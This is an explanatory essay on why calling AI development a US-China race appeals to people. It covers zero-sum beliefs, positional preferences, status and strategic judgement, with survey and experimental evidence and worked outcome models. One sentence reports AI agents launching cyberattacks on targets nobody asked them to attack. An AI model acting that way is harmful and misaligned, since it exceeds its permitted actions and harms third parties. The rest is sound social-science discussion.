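# Zero-sum beliefs, positional preferences and the appeal of the AI race

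## What it means to call AI development a race

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, mainly between the United States and China and among the leading companies in each. Calling it a race implies that one side wins and the rest lose, and that anyone who slows down for safety helps their rivals. A government that thinks of AI this way has a reason to keep going even if it believes the technology is dangerous.

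Part of the AI race's appeal may come from how people think about competition. Psychologists and economists have studied three relevant tendencies: people often believe that a rival's gain is their own loss, they often want more than others have, and they compete for rank. It is hard to say how much these tendencies add to the race's appeal, because there are also practical reasons for wanting to be ahead.

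### The argument over slowing down in autumn 2026

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed a slowdown, not a halt, that would start by putting outside evaluators inside every leading company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the last step would be to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments.

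Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the call, as Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, opposed it and thought each company could set its own pace.

President Donald Trump answered within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and should stay in front "because whoever wins AI wins," according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also called the warnings a hoax, according to Garekar in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), so he refused both because he doubted the danger and because he wanted to keep the lead. Two weeks later he ruled out governing AI jointly with Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader. According to KSL's *Trump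 says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, his reason was that joint governance would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese counterparts. Trump was worried about a smaller American lead, whereas Amodei had been worried about harm from AI itself.

A leader can call AI a race and still make agreements with a rival country. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary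 Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Two ways to describe success

Relative-advantage framing treats success with AI as being ahead of a rival, and its most common form is race framing. In absolute-outcome framing, success depends on how well things turn out, whoever is ahead. "Whoever wins AI wins" is almost purely race framing, since it contains nothing about what AI would do for Americans or anybody else. Huamani also reported Altman's position that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness, which fits absolute-outcome framing.

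Few people judge AI development only by its absolute outcomes or only by who is ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down but also insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic, in a paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, wrote that democracies must lead in developing the technology. Trump also made a claim about absolute outcomes when he said he expected AI to do far more good than bad (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The public mixes the two as well. In a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half said the same of competing with China, so at least roughly a quarter must have held both views.

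The two framings are therefore ways of talking and cannot be used to sort people into camps. A person's use of race framing also does not show why that person, or the audience, finds it convincing.

### Four reasons to think that the lead is what counts

Imagine a listener who hears that whoever wins AI wins, and agrees. The agreement could come from any of four places.

Someone who hears AI development called a race may hold a zero-sum belief, which is the belief that one party's gains come at another's expense, whether or not they do. Some situations are zero-sum, such as two firms bidding for a single contract. Much of what people hope for from AI is not, since a cancer drug designed with AI in Shanghai would also cure patients in Ohio. Someone with a zero-sum belief about AI overlooks or denies such cases, and counts Chinese progress as an American loss before knowing what the progress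 is.

A positional preference is a preference for having more than others, even if it means having less oneself. People with this preference may know that both countries can gain from AI and still dislike an arrangement under which China gains more.

Status is a rank in a group that exists because others recognise it. A wish for status closely resembles a positional preference, but someone who wants recognition gains nothing from a lead that nobody notices and a good deal from one that everybody wrongly believes in. A country's reputation can differ from the position its leader claims for it. In July 2026, while Trump was saying that the United States led, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought their own country was, as Seth and Quaggin reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

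The remaining possibility is a strategic judgement. The listener may care only about how things turn out at home, and conclude that whichever country leads will be able to coerce the others. American officials under President Biden acted partly on this view when they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that some of them feared the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, would gain irreversible dominance. Amodei holds a version of this view too, and would have American companies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei on this and objects that he does not specify which capability the lead is in, how large it would have to be or how long it would last. Psychology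 cannot settle these questions about weapons, industry and time, and a person who worries about coercion need not have any of the three tendencies.

### Three outcomes for two countries

Suppose a score out of 100 measures how well a country does overall, including its health, income and safety. In outcome A, one's own country and its rival both prosper, and the rival does slightly better. In outcome B, one's own country is well ahead of the rival but worse off than in A. Outcome C is a catastrophe that ruins both.

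| Outcome | Own country | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| B | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Someone who judges these by their own country's outcome ranks them A, B, C. If they judge only by their country's lead over the rival, the ranking is B, C, A, which means they prefer shared catastrophe to shared prosperity with the rival ten points ahead.

Most people presumably care about both things to some extent. Let *w* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a person puts on the lead, with the rest going to the country's own score. Economists call this weight the degree of positionality. The value of an outcome is then

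(1 − *w*) × own + *w* × (own − rival) = own − *w* × rival.

A is worth 80 − 90*w*, B is worth 60 − 30*w* and C is worth 5 − 5*w*. B is worth more than A once *w* exceeds one third, so a fairly moderate preference for being ahead is enough to make someone give up 20 points of their own country's welfare for the lead. C is worth more than A only when *w* exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88, so someone would have to care almost exclusively about being ahead to choose catastrophe over A.

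The realistic danger is that a country will rush for B and risk ending up at C, not that it will choose catastrophe outright. Take a person with *w* at one half, for whom A is worth 35, B is worth 45 and C is worth 2.5. If they judge a gamble by its average value, they will accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 10/42.5, or nearly 24 per cent, rather than settle for A. A person who cares only about their own country's score would accept no risk to get from A to B, because their country scores lower in B.

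Someone with a strict zero-sum belief, by contrast, thinks that the only possible outcomes are ways of dividing a fixed total, such as (60, 40) or (45, 55). The scores in A add up to 170, those in B to 90 and those in C to 10, so on this view none of the three could happen. If the total is 100, a country that scores *x* leaves its rival 100 − *x* and has a lead of 2*x* − 100, which goes up whenever *x* goes up. The outcome with the highest score therefore always has the biggest lead, and the person can sincerely say that beating China and doing well are the same thing. They do not see that a high score and a big lead can conflict, whereas someone with a positional preference can see this and chooses between them.

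Suppose a speaker convinces an audience that A is possible. Listeners who had a zero-sum belief and want their own country to prosper now have a reason to aim for A. Listeners with a strong positional preference don't, because they would turn A down.

The strategist disputes the table's scores. If the rival can use its ten-point advantage to dictate terms, (80, 90) would later become something like (20, 95), so B is the better choice for someone who cares only about their own country's score. Someone who wants status would also want to know which country the rest of the world believes is ahead, which the table doesn't show.

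### Frames, and how to test them

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some aspects and leaves out others. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in the United States and China framed DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model caused alarm in Washington in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips that met the limits of American export controls. American officials treated the chips as evidence that the controls had gaps, while Chinese state media treated the same chips as evidence that a blockade had failed. Users of the American forum Reddit connected them with Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese platform Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

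Liu and Widder conclude more broadly that talk of an AI race helps create the race. In their account, officials use such talk to justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. This is a plausible account of how rivalry reinforces itself. But a comparison of texts can show only how people talk, not whether the talk changed anyone's mind. The rivalry might also have a basis other than talk, however much talk has added to it.

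Researchers use survey experiments to test whether a frame persuades people. They randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in answers to the text if it is too large to be due to chance. Suppose that 1,000 people read that a slowdown would let China get ahead, and another 1,000 read a neutral paragraph about AI. If 45 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second support slowing down, the estimated effect of the race text is a fall in support of ten percentage points.

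In the simplest framing experiments, the two texts state the same fact in different words, for instance that nine in ten patients survive or that one in ten dies. A text about China getting ahead also makes a claim about the world, and readers who turn against a slowdown after reading it may be responding sensibly to what they take to be new information. A ten-point effect would therefore show that race framing changes readers' views, but not why.

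Researchers need to test whether zero-sum beliefs, positional preferences and the wish for status make race framing more persuasive. They can start by measuring these tendencies before participants read a text, then check whether the race text shifts the views of high scorers more than those of low scorers. A positive result would be some evidence, but not strong evidence, since people with strong zero-sum beliefs may also trust China less or doubt that AI is dangerous. An experiment that changes the belief itself would be more convincing. If randomly chosen participants first learn how both countries could gain, and the race text then has less effect on them, zero-sum belief probably explains part of the text's appeal. For positional preferences, participants could choose between outcomes like A and B after reading that neither country would be able to coerce the other, which would rule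 out fear of coercion as a reason for choosing B.

If the race text affects high and low scorers equally, the tendencies explain little. If its effect disappears once readers learn that the leader could not coerce anyone, a strategic judgement explains it better. Presidents and chief executives seldom take part in such surveys, so the evidence about them is mostly what they say and do in public. Trump's remark in Ireland is compatible with all four explanations.

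## Zero-sum beliefs and where they come from

George Foster, an anthropologist who studied rural Mexico, proposed in *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965) that many societies share an unspoken assumption that the good things in life exist in a fixed quantity. On this view, work and trade only move wealth from one household to another, so a neighbour who prospers must have taken something from the rest. Foster opened the article with a passage from Hsiao-Tung Fei and Chih-I Chang, who held that people's behaviour grows out of assumptions they don't usually know they have.

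In a village with a fixed amount of farmland, the zero-sum assumption is nearly true, because a family that buys a field leaves less land for everyone else. Sixty years after Foster proposed his idea, a team of economists tested it on Americans in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026). They point out that livestock, authority and social standing were also limited in small preindustrial societies, and that the belief may outlast the conditions that made it accurate. Once an economy grows, the belief is wrong about wages and medicines, though it is still correct about fields and seats in parliament.

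### What the belief is and what it is not

Davidai and Tepper's review *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (2023) defines these beliefs without regard to how resources are actually distributed, so a zero-sum belief can be correct.

Surveys usually measure something looser than belief in a fixed total. Respondents say whether one side's gain generally means a loss for the other, but not how big the loss is. Someone who thinks that a Chinese gain of 10 means a loss of 3 for the United States would agree, even though the total rises by 7. Chinoy and colleagues also count the belief that the losers lose more than the winners gain. A high score shows that a person expects harm from other people's success, but not necessarily that they think the total is fixed.

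Competitiveness is a liking for contests or a drive to win them, which is different from believing that a situation is zero-sum. People who see a situation as zero-sum may want to avoid it. Davidai, White and Gregorich (2022) argue in *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* that people avoid such situations when they can, even when taking part could benefit them.

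Zero-sum belief is different from distrust, which is the expectation that others will cheat or do harm. A chess player can trust an opponent completely and still know that only one of them can win. In surveys, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs tend to trust others less, but Davidai and Tepper warn that either could cause the other, and that scarcity might cause both.

Envy is a feeling about someone else's good fortune and requires no theory of where the fortune came from. People can envy a friend's inheritance while knowing that they lost nothing by it. Zero-sum belief adds a grievance to the envy, because the friend now seems to have taken something from them.

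### Measuring the belief in 20,400 Americans

Chinoy and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023. The sample was broadly similar to the country's population in age, gender, race, income and state. Respondents rated four statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

- If one ethnic group in the United States becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of other groups.
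- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money in international trade, the other country generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of other classes.

The researchers combined the four answers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between people. The four weights were similar, between 0.40 and 0.55, and the sum captured a little over half of the variation (an eigenvalue of 2.30, where four perfectly correlated answers would give 4). The researchers then rescaled the sum to run from 0, for the least zero-sum respondent, to 1, for the most.

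A plain average of the four answers gives almost the same results. For example, someone who agrees about trade and income (4 points each), is neutral about ethnic groups (3) and disagrees about citizenship (2) averages 3.25, or 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample mean was about 0.51. Agreement was most common on the question about income classes. On trade, the closest of the four to rivalry over AI, unusually many people neither agreed nor disagreed.

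People who scored higher on zero-sum beliefs gave more support to redistribution, to affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and to restrictions on immigration. These positions span left and right, but all are consistent with believing that one group gains at another's expense. Someone who thinks the rich gain at the expense of the poor can see taxing them as repairing a harm, just as someone who thinks immigrants gain at the expense of citizens can see keeping them out as preventing one. High scorers also tended to favour spending on national defence, though the researchers did not explain why.

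Self-interest doesn't account for the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1 for awareness of sex discrimination and support for affirmative action, the most zero-sum women scored about 0.22 higher than the least zero-sum women, and among men the gap was about 0.36. The equivalent gap in support for redistribution was 0.13 in households with incomes under $25,000 and 0.20 in those above $100,000, who would presumably pay for it. (Davidai and Tepper's review reports that zero-sum beliefs about wealth go with *less* support for redistribution, and cites an earlier version of this same study. The published results point the other way.)

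Part of the link between the index and policy views comes from overlap in the questions. When the researchers removed the question closest to each policy, such as the income question when predicting support for redistribution, the associations fell by about half. The associations also held when the researchers controlled for party, education, trust and the belief that success is a matter of luck.

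Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans on zero-sum belief on average, but the two distributions overlap heavily, and the belief helps more to explain disagreements within each party. Democrats in the most zero-sum quarter of the sample were disproportionately likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that his rhetoric appealed to them because it set groups against each other, for example China against the United States. Among Republicans, zero-sum belief made no significant difference to the Trump vote, perhaps because most would have voted for their party's candidate anyway.

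These results are associations. They cannot show that zero-sum belief makes people favour a policy or candidate, because people may also get the belief from their existing politics.

### Family history, age and economic growth

Chinoy and colleagues also looked for the origins of zero-sum beliefs by asking respondents about their parents and grandparents. Respondents rated their own household's income, and that of earlier generations, on a five-step scale relative to other families at the time. For each step respondents had climbed above their parents, their zero-sum score was 0.022 lower, or 0.044 lower among people with the same current relative income. Both figures are much smaller than the typical difference between two people (the standard deviation is 0.22). Climbing seems to matter more than falling, since families that had moved down were not clearly more zero-sum.

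Immigrants averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people with no immigrant parent or grandparent. The researchers think this is because many immigrant families have seen themselves prosper without making anyone else poorer.

Slavery is the opposite case, a system in which one person's gain was another's loss. Black respondents had the highest average zero-sum score of any racial group, about 0.58. Those who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.02 higher than other Black respondents, but this comparison is weak because 44 per cent of Black respondents did not know whether they had one. Among White respondents the gap was 0.14. The survey let people describe in their own words what they considered enslavement, including indentured servitude and wartime imprisonment. People with a bleak view of society may be more likely to describe their family's history as enslavement. Census records avoid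 this problem. Respondents who grew up in counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 were also more zero-sum, though the difference was small.

Younger Americans scored higher on zero-sum beliefs than older ones, and *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) found the same pattern among British adults. People might become less zero-sum as they age. Or the generations might differ because they grew up in different economies. Incomes in the poorer half of the American population grew quickly before 1970 and slowly afterwards. Data from a single country cannot separate these explanations, because everyone of the same age grew up in the same years.

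The World Values Survey, which has asked the same questions for decades, makes it possible to avoid this problem. About 192,000 respondents in 72 countries placed themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone." Because countries grew at different times, Chinoy and colleagues could compare people of the same age whose childhoods had differed in prosperity. Those who had experienced faster growth in their first 20 years held less zero-sum beliefs. The effect is modest. Growth five percentage points a year faster, an enormous difference over two decades, went with a score about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

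In the international data too, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs leaned left, wanted more redistribution and were more hostile to immigration. But the single question is a rough substitute for the four-part index, since the correlation between them was only 0.18 among 8,801 Americans who answered both.

### One mindset or many beliefs

Researchers disagree about whether people have a general tendency to see the world as zero-sum. Andrews-Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Zero-Sum Mindset and its Discontents* that people do. They conclude from nine studies with 3,297 people in Britain and the United States that a zero-sum view of the world undermines trust and cooperation. For *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale*, Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues (2018) gave a general questionnaire to people in 43 nations. They found that scores had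 the same meaning for whole countries as for individuals, as one would expect of a worldview.

*The politics of zero-sum thinking* (Davidai and Ongis, 2019) found, in six studies with 3,223 participants, that both liberals and conservatives saw life as zero-sum when it suited them. Conservatives did so when someone challenged the existing order, for instance over race, and liberals did so when someone upheld it, for instance over the distribution of wealth. If this is right, people often use the belief to argue for a position they already hold.

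The data from Chinoy and colleagues partly support both views. Answers to the four questions were positively correlated, so people who are zero-sum about one thing tend to be zero-sum about others. But the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.57, so answers to one question account for between 8 and 32 per cent of the variation in answers to another. Republicans were more zero-sum than Democrats about non-citizens and less so about income, much as Davidai and Ongis would predict. Democrats were also more zero-sum about ethnic groups, which seems to contradict that prediction, but the question didn't specify which group was getting richer, and Democrats may have pictured White people getting richer at Black people's expense.

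Davidai and Tepper think that people hold both general zero-sum beliefs and zero-sum beliefs about specific domains, and that each kind can strengthen the other. They cite research in which perceived discrimination against men strengthened men's zero-sum beliefs about gender but did not change their general beliefs. A person's score for general zero-sum belief is therefore at best a rough guide to how they see rivalry over AI. Their beliefs about China and the United States probably matter more, and are also easier to change.

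### Threat, scarcity and lack of thought

Davidai and Tepper sort the causes of zero-sum belief into three groups, one of which is threat. Negotiators who expect a competitive counterpart are more likely than those who expect a friendly one to assume that the two sides' interests conflict, and employees with a domineering boss become more inclined to see success at work as zero-sum. Feeling threatened is enough to have this effect, even if the threat isn't real.

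Scarcity has a similar effect. In one experiment, people who read gloomy economic forecasts became more zero-sum in their thinking. Comparing oneself with someone richer can also increase zero-sum thinking, and so can inequality. People who perceive more inequality are more inclined to think that one person can get rich only at others' expense (Davidai, 2023). People even imagine scarcity where there is none. Students who saw that a class had already received many high grades expected the next grade to be lower, although the teacher could give any number of high grades.

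The last group of causes concerns how much thought people give to a situation. In a purchase, it is obvious that the buyer has less money and the seller has more. The benefits are harder to notice because they are spread out over time and among people who never meet. Davidai and Tepper report that people with training in economics are much less likely to see trade and immigration as zero-sum. The training may lead them to follow the longer chain of effects, though people who choose to study economics may also have differed from the start.

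Some researchers trace zero-sum beliefs to human evolution, arguing that nomadic ancestors who could not accumulate wealth really did compete over a fixed supply. Davidai and Tepper point out that this is hard to reconcile with how people view barter. People are less likely to see an exchange as zero-sum when it is barter than when it involves money, even though barter is closer to ancestral life.

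A false belief can also survive for social reasons. Gavrilets and Seabright (2025), in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, built a mathematical model in which beliefs spread when the people who hold them do better. If people meet at random, accurate beliefs replace inaccurate ones. If they mostly meet people who think as they do, or feel pressure to conform, inaccurate beliefs can persist, and leaders can benefit from creating closed groups where they do. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

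### Their gain is our loss, but not the reverse

In a strictly zero-sum contest between China and the United States, either country's gain is the other's loss. But in seven studies, Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found that people more readily believe that others gain at their expense than that they gain at others' expense. Their American participants tended to believe that when China gains, the United States loses, but that when the United States gains, the whole world benefits, including China.

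The studies covered negotiations, political parties, workplace hierarchies and relations between countries. In some, each participant judged both directions, and in others, separate groups judged one direction each. On international relations, participants rated statements such as "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy," which Davidai and Tepper give as a sample item.

Wording alone cannot explain the asymmetry that Roberts and Davidai found. Smithson and Shou (2016), in *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, showed that people's agreement with a zero-sum statement depends on how it is arranged, even though a strict believer should accept every arrangement equally. But Roberts and Davidai's asymmetry disappeared when participants judged how other parties affect each other. Americans were less likely to think that China gains at the expense of countries in which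 they had no stake.

Threat explains more of the asymmetry between how people see a rival's gains and how they see their own. The more participants felt threatened by a rival country, party or colleague, the more they saw the rival's gains as their own losses, but threat did not affect how much they thought their own gains harmed the rival. Roberts and Davidai also tested this experimentally. When they reassured participants about their own side's strengths, for example by affirming America's advantage over China, the asymmetry disappeared.

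An American could defend the asymmetry by arguing that Chinese growth pays for missiles aimed at American ships, while American growth mostly pays for Chinese exports. Surveys use a looser definition, under which harm can run in one direction only, so the two beliefs don't strictly contradict each other. The results on political parties make this defence harder to accept in general. Republicans and Democrats each believed that their own party's success benefits all voters and that the other party's success benefits only that party's voters, and they cannot both be right. A reminder of American strengths also seems unlikely to change how anyone thinks Chinese money is spent. Still, none of this proves that fear of a particular Chinese gain is mistaken.

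### Does the belief change what people do?

Balietti and Marino-Fages, economists at Heidelberg and Durham, tried to change people's zero-sum beliefs and see what else changed. They ran a preregistered experiment with 2,116 British adults in August 2024. Half described a time in their education or career when someone had to lose out for someone else to succeed. The other half described a time when several people could succeed without harming one another. Everyone then worked through three short scenarios, as a neighbourhood leader, the head of a technology firm and an official in a country with a trade advantage. The options were worded to fit the outlook each person had been assigned. The tasks did not refer to charity or redistribution.

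The experiment had a two-by-two design, so the researchers also told a random half of each group where their household stood in the world's income distribution. Most ranked higher than they had thought, by 2.4 deciles on average.

After the exercises, participants in the zero-sum group scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a six-item measure of zero-sum belief, while their views on fate and personal control didn't change. Each participant then had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to a charity fighting poverty abroad. Among the 1,050 people who had not learned their income rank, 83 per cent of the positive-sum group gave something, compared with 76 per cent of the zero-sum group. The average gift was 54p in the positive-sum group and 51p in the zero-sum group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

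Participants also rated their support for global redistribution, an international body to carry it out, globalization and migration from poorer countries. The zero-sum group's ratings were 0.1 to 0.2 points lower on all four ten-point scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The exercises had almost no effect on giving among people who had learned their income rank. Balietti and Marino-Fages suggest that people who think gains come at others' expense feel some responsibility when they discover how well off they are. That is plausible, but the main result still holds in only half of the sample. Averaged over both halves, the share of people giving fell by about three percentage points.

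There was no neutral group either, so the positive-sum exercise might have caused the gap by making people more generous. Remembering a time when somebody had to lose could also put people in a worse mood, which might itself reduce giving. However, other experiments point the same way. Davidai and Tepper cite several in which zero-sum beliefs about the workplace made people less willing to help their colleagues.

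In the British data, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs expressed more support for global redistribution, which resembles what Chinoy and colleagues found in America. But inducing the belief made people less likely to give and didn't raise their stated support. So a passing zero-sum thought probably isn't what makes zero-sum people favour redistribution in surveys.

### Hearing that a rival has advanced in AI

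These studies covered trade, wealth and politics rather than AI, so applying them to AI is an inference. Americans who hear that a Chinese laboratory has built a better model will probably see it as a loss for America, and will be less ready to see an American breakthrough as a loss for China. News of a Chinese advance combines the causes that Davidai and Tepper describe. It is threatening, it often concerns scarce goods such as advanced chips, and how the advance might help Americans is harder to work out than how it might hurt them. People in countries with no stake in the contest should react less strongly.

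The belief that a Chinese advance hurts America should be strongest among people who think their country is behind. In July 2026, three times as many Americans thought the United States was behind as thought it was ahead. A president who tells them that the country is leading may reassure them while also presenting AI as a contest, and it is hard to say which would have more effect.

The British experiment suggests that such effects would be modest, since its exercises did not detectably change opinions on policy. Balietti and Marino-Fages note that political messages could have a larger effect because they tie the idea to a particular policy and a concrete loss.

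People may also support racing because of what they think the other side believes. *Second order zero sum misbeliefs* (2025), a set of 12 studies with 2,615 participants, found that people consistently overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are, in part because they assume others are purely self-interested. If Americans and Chinese make this mistake about each other, each could prepare for a contest with one winner because they expect the other to treat AI that way, even if most people in both countries think both could gain.

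## Positional preferences and how strong they are

People who don't hold zero-sum beliefs can still want to be ahead of others. A positional preference is a preference for having more than others, even if that means having less than one otherwise could. Someone with this preference may understand that everyone in town could become richer and still choose to be the richest person in a poorer town.

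The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in the 1970s (Frank, 2005, *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*). Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, did much to develop the idea. He calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have, and nonpositional if its value depends little on this comparison. Frank writes that most people would choose a house of 3,000 square feet where others have 2,000 over one of 4,000 where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. Houses are therefore more positional than holidays, though people care about both size and rank in each case.

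### The two-worlds question

For *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of hypothetical worlds. In the first world of one pair, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so respondents who chose the first world gave up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

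The share of people who chose the lower income and higher rank was 56 per cent with the two worlds in one order and 38 per cent with the order reversed. When the question was about holidays, only about 20 per cent chose rank. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that collects findings from four such studies, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods.

Economists turn such choices into a number with the same formula as in the earlier example of two countries, usually written with different letters:

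*U* = *x* − *γy*

*U* is how good the person finds the outcome, *x* is what the person has, *y* is what others have on average, and *γ* (gamma) is the degree of positionality, previously written as *w*. If *γ* is 0.4, a $100 raise that everybody receives is worth as much to the person as a $60 raise that nobody else receives.

The poorer world is worth 50 − 25*γ* and the richer world 100 − 200*γ*, in thousands of dollars. The poorer world is better if 175*γ* is more than 50, so anyone who chooses it has a *γ* above 50/175, or about 0.29. In general, the threshold is the difference in one's own amounts divided by the difference in other people's.

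The holiday question offered a choice between one week while others had none and two weeks while others had four. Its threshold was (2 − 1)/(4 − 0), or 0.25. Respondents therefore needed slightly weaker positional preferences to choose rank than in the income question, yet far fewer chose it. This suggests that people compare incomes more than holidays.

### The positional treadmill

In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), Frank describes some job candidates who start wearing expensive suits to interviews. The other candidates now make a worse impression unless they buy expensive suits too. Once they all do, everyone has less money and the same chance of getting the job as before. This is a positional treadmill, in which everyone spends money to get ahead but the ranking stays the same.

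The formula shows how sensible people can end up on the treadmill. Suppose two workers have a *γ* of 0.4 for income and don't compare their leisure. Each can work longer hours, gaining income worth 10 and losing leisure worth 7. A worker who does this alone gains 3, while the other loses 4 by falling behind. If both do it, each gets 10 − 7 − 4, or −1. Each worker is 3 better off working longer, whatever the other does, but when both do it they end up worse off than if neither had.

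The trap depends on people comparing some things more than others. If the two workers compared leisure as much as income, each would take some comfort in the other's lost free time, and the longer hours would leave both of them 1.8 better off. Frank likewise argues that military arms races would not happen if countries compared their living standards as much as their weapons.

Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, tested for this effect by asking university students to choose repeatedly between a higher income and shorter working hours. When the choice did not affect their income relative to others, 36 per cent chose the higher income. The share was 47 per cent when choosing shorter hours would leave them earning less than others. The jobs were imaginary, but comparison alone made about one in nine students willing to give up free time.

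### Later estimates

A single two-worlds question shows only whether someone's *γ* is above or below one threshold. For a narrower estimate, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption*, asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica seven questions about income. The students chose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content, which was meant to help them set aside their own circumstances.

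In society A, the grandchild always earned 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000 at the time) and the average was 360,000. In society B, the average stayed at 240,000, while the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 in the first question to 200,000 in the last. A student who preferred B at 285,000 but not at 270,000 had a *γ* between 0.125 and 0.25.

The average *γ* was 0.40 for income, about 0.50 for cars and housing, and a little under 0.40 for insurance and holidays, so even the supposedly nonpositional goods were fairly positional. But few students were close to the average. On income, 44 per cent had a *γ* below 0.125 and 31 per cent had one above 0.83. Half of the low group chose society A even in the first question, where the grandchild earned the same in both societies, so they apparently preferred other people to be richer when the grandchild earned no less.

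Swedish adults were more positional about income. In *Positional Concerns through the Life Cycle*, Akay and Martinsson (2012) reanalysed a 2007 survey and reported an average *γ* of 0.56 for income, 0.54 for cars and 0.29 for leisure. Nearly half of those who answered the most demanding income question would rather have a future relative earn 14,800 kronor a month where the average was 13,450 than earn 27,000 where the average was 30,000.

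At first sight, Germans seem less concerned with rank than the Harvard respondents. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between receiving €3,000 a month while others received €2,000 and receiving €4,000 while others received €6,000. About 33 per cent chose the lower income. Unlike the Harvard respondents, the Germans could also say they had no preference, which probably reduced the number choosing rank. Their child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than the larger amount.

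Mageli, Mannberg and Heen (2021), in *With whom, and about what, do we compare*, gave 2,018 people, most of them in Europe, the option of equal incomes. Respondents could choose to earn $6,300 a month while others earned $7,900, to earn $5,100 while others earned $4,300, or to have everyone earn $5,100.

| Survey | *γ* needed to choose rank | Share choosing rank on income | Extra options |
|---|---|---|---|
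| Solnick and Hemenway, Harvard | 0.29 | 56% or 38%, depending on order | None |
| Alpizar and colleagues, Costa Rica | 0.25 | 52% | None |
| Akay and Martinsson, Sweden | 0.25 | 76% | None |
| Behringer and colleagues, Germany | 0.25 | 33% | No preference |
| Mageli and colleagues, mostly Europe | 0.33 | 38% when compared with society | Equality, no preference and a worse option |

Over all versions of the income question, 39 per cent chose equality, 27 per cent chose the highest income and 24 per cent chose to be ahead. The formula cannot explain the choice of equality, because anybody with a *γ* above zero should prefer earning $5,100 while others earn $4,300 to a world where everyone earns $5,100. People who chose equality gave up $1,200 a month without getting a lead, so they may have cared about fairness or about not falling behind. In a survey with only two worlds, some of them would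 presumably have chosen the poorer one, and researchers would have counted them as wanting to be ahead.

More people also chose to be ahead of the average person in society (38 per cent) than ahead of colleagues (20 per cent) or friends (16 per cent). Mageli and colleagues had expected people to compete hardest with those close to them, and Frank too argues that local comparisons matter most. To explain the result, Mageli and colleagues suggest that people feel more generous towards others they care about. If so, the same person could be far more positional towards a distant rival than towards a friend.

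### What the estimates imply for the three outcomes

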